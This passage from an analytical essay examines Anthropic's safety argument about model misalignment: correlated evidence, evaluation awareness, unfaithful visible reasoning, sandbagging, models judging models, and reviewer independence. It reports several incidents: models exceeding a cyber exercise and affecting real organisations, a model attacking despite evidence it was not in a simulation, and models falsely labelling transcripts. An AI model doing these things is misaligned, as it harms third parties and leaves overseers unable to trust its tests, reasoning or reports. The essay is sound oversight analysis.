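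### Four legs and the assumption beneath them

Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", has four legs. Anthropic gives each its own verbal likelihood:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the training of these particular models produced it.
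- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of these claims carries a percentage, so suppose that "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. If the legs fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.64%. If the other three fail whenever the first does, they add nothing to it, and the chance is 20%. "Very unlikely" would fairly describe 0.64% but not 20%.

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. It is the main reason to expect the legs to fail together, because without it, an absence of bad behaviour in earlier models, in training or in the assessment might only mean that the models had hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and lists as a limitation of the report that the models'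 covert capabilities could be stronger than it believes.

The earlier formula for two legs shows how much this matters. If all four legs fail when Claim 1 is false, and "unlikely" again means 20%, the doubt about Claim 3 is at most 80% of 0.64% plus 20%, or 20.5%. This bound is too pessimistic, because a model that can conceal misalignment may not be misaligned. If 10% of models with strong covert capabilities were severely misaligned, the doubt would be 2.5%. Four-fifths of that would still come from the possibility that Claim 1 is false, so new evidence about Claim 1 would be far more useful than a fifth leg.

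### Tests that understate ability

The evidence for Claim 1 is mainly that the models do badly on tests of the relevant abilities, such as reasoning without writing it down. Every inability argument relies on similar evidence. If the tests miss what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, all the claims that rely on its limits lose support together.

Measuring ability has become harder as models improve. Axios reports that Anthropic has less confidence in its assessment because task-based tests no longer register gains in capability. Results for one model can also differ greatly between measures. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or roughly one month of normal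 progress.

Anthropic has relied on staff opinion where tests were not informative enough. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. This conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, identified problems with the survey, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Even a perfectly designed survey of this size could not establish much. If 17% of comparable staff disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would have about a one in 20 chance of containing no dissenters. Colleagues also see the same internal results and hear the same opinions, so their answers are far from independent.

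METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report's section on this subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement is about how capable the models were, which is what an inability argument most needs to establish.

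### Models that recognise a test

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell that someone is testing it. Good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would not help, just as testing a drug pump with water for more hours gives little evidence of how it will handle a thicker drug.

Anthropic's measurements suggest that evaluation awareness is increasing. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores each transcript of a behavioural audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal states connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three slightly earlier models.

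The post mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. That effect matters more than the percentage. Suppose an audit finds bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts, and the model behaved perfectly in the 43% where awareness of the test affected its choices. The rate in the other 57% would be about 1.8%, which is not much worse. But the scenarios that offer the greatest temptation may also be the easiest to recognise as tests. In that case, the audit contains almost no information about the situations that matter most, and correcting for the 43% cannot supply it.

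Anthropic says another limitation of the August report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but claims that this only partly undermines the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the assessment considerably, and far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. A harmless model that recognises a test has no dangerous behaviour to hide, so evaluation awareness could have little effect on most models and still make the test unreliable for the few dangerous ones it needs to catch.

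It can be hard to tell whether better test results mean that a model is safer. In a recent test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. The improvement would be evidence of safety if it came from better training, but if it came from greater awareness, there would be reason to trust all the recent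 test results less.

### Reliance on visible reasoning

Most frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of bad intentions. Testers use this reasoning to check for evaluation awareness, monitors use it to spot dangerous behaviour in deployment, and investigators use it to explain incidents. If the written reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its decisions, all three kinds of evidence become less reliable.

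METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was low. Its main disagreement was over misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests might miss.

Anthropic later found a clear example while investigating four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic reports that in one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. The environment contained clear evidence that it was not, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was not in a simulation, it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked.

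The reasoning in that transcript would have misled anyone who used it to explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic adds that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise they had been given. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of a hidden plan, but they still reduce confidence that visible reasoning records what a model knows.

Models' visible reasoning is also becoming harder to rely on for monitoring. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models solve more and more hard problems without showing any reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute does not think that other methods can fully replace reasoning monitoring yet. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that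 the ability to reason without writing anything down closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers therefore cannot expect the problem to stay the same size as their models improve, and a safety argument that relied on one model's visible reasoning needs new evidence before it can support the same conclusion about a newer model.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues use 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities to study how oversight is likely to change. They warn that AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor during use and investigate after an incident. In a safety argument, developers would hope to use each of these stages to correct mistakes made at an earlier one.

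### The same models as subject and judge

Developers use models to review other models' work because there is too much of it for people to read. After finding the first incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

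Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but it cannot show that the search is very reliable. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. All four also happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident could be harder to detect.

Using Claude to judge Claude adds a further risk, because the judge may miss the same misconduct that a closely related model failed to recognize when it acted. Knight and Leveson's programmers shared mistakes without any contact, and models from one family have much more in common than those programmers did. The judge could also be deliberately biased. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models in simulated high-stakes situations and found cases in which models gave transcripts false labels to influence what would happen later. The simulations do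 not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised the concern that developers who know which measurements they will use may end up training models to do well on them. This objection is reasonable and may have improved the report, but the review is not a separate line of argument for safety, because an assessor who doubts Claude's honesty has the same reason to doubt its review.

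### One company behind every leg

Anthropic's staff trained the models, chose most of the tests, ran the monitoring and wrote the argument, so an oversight by the company can affect evidence that appears independent. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident disclosed by then had gone undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office concluded that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Mowshowitz likewise asks whether Anthropic can be sure its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, though he accepts that pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light.

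How much outside review helps depends on what the reviewers can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The three METR researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though they say that it removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the result as METR questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. The reviewers could find errors of reasoning but had no separate evidence, so their review resembles the independent assessment that Littlewood and colleagues warned against counting as a second leg of an argument.

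METR's November review of the section on research and development came closer to providing a second line of argument, because METR had extensive non-public data as well as the report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among evaluators' needs, meaning they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be an effective check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The post quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have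 "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

The objection about authority matters most for enforcement. For confidence in the argument, it matters more whether METR's evaluators share the assumptions of the people they evaluate. Friends in the same research community may read the same papers and worry about the same eight pathways, even if nobody pressures them. But METR has publicly said that one of Anthropic's conclusions lacked adequate support, so closeness has not prevented serious criticism.

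METR has repeatedly accepted that the risk was low while disputing parts of the argument for that conclusion. These judgements are consistent, since a claim can be true even if the argument for it fails, but they suggest that some of METR's confidence comes from a general view of what current models can do. That view will justify less confidence as models become more capable, so METR will have to rely more on the written argument.

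### Is high assurance within reach?

Anthropic presented its pilot as practice for a time when safety arguments would have to justify real decisions. Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which the company's policy would require such an argument, but Anthropic wrote that the pilot reflected the kind of evidence it expected to need for models that did. The hope is that developers will learn to make stronger arguments before their models become dangerous enough to require them.

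In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that developers would manage in time to show that the risk of the most extreme outcomes is very low, which is what he meant by "high-assurance". The record since then gives his view some support, because safety arguments have improved but have so far not kept up with the growing difficulty of what they have to show. Anthropic's reports have become longer and more systematic, with the August report reaching 186 pages. Over the same period, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, while evaluation awareness increased and visible reasoning became less dependable.

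Companies also need a reason to act when their safety argument is weak. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses, complained that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a developer that fails to make a convincing case can rate the risk higher and release the model anyway, although a commitment that no company could keep would be of little use.

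Others value the reports even if they never support a numerical estimate. Mowshowitz was sceptical at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much it could have kept private, some of it alarming. He rejects several of the August report's claims but still considers it a modest reason for optimism. Goemans and colleagues likewise wrote their template without numbers.

Preparing evidence for outsiders can also uncover problems directly. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the models had internet access. Staff came across that set in August 2026 while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and which nobody had noticed until then.
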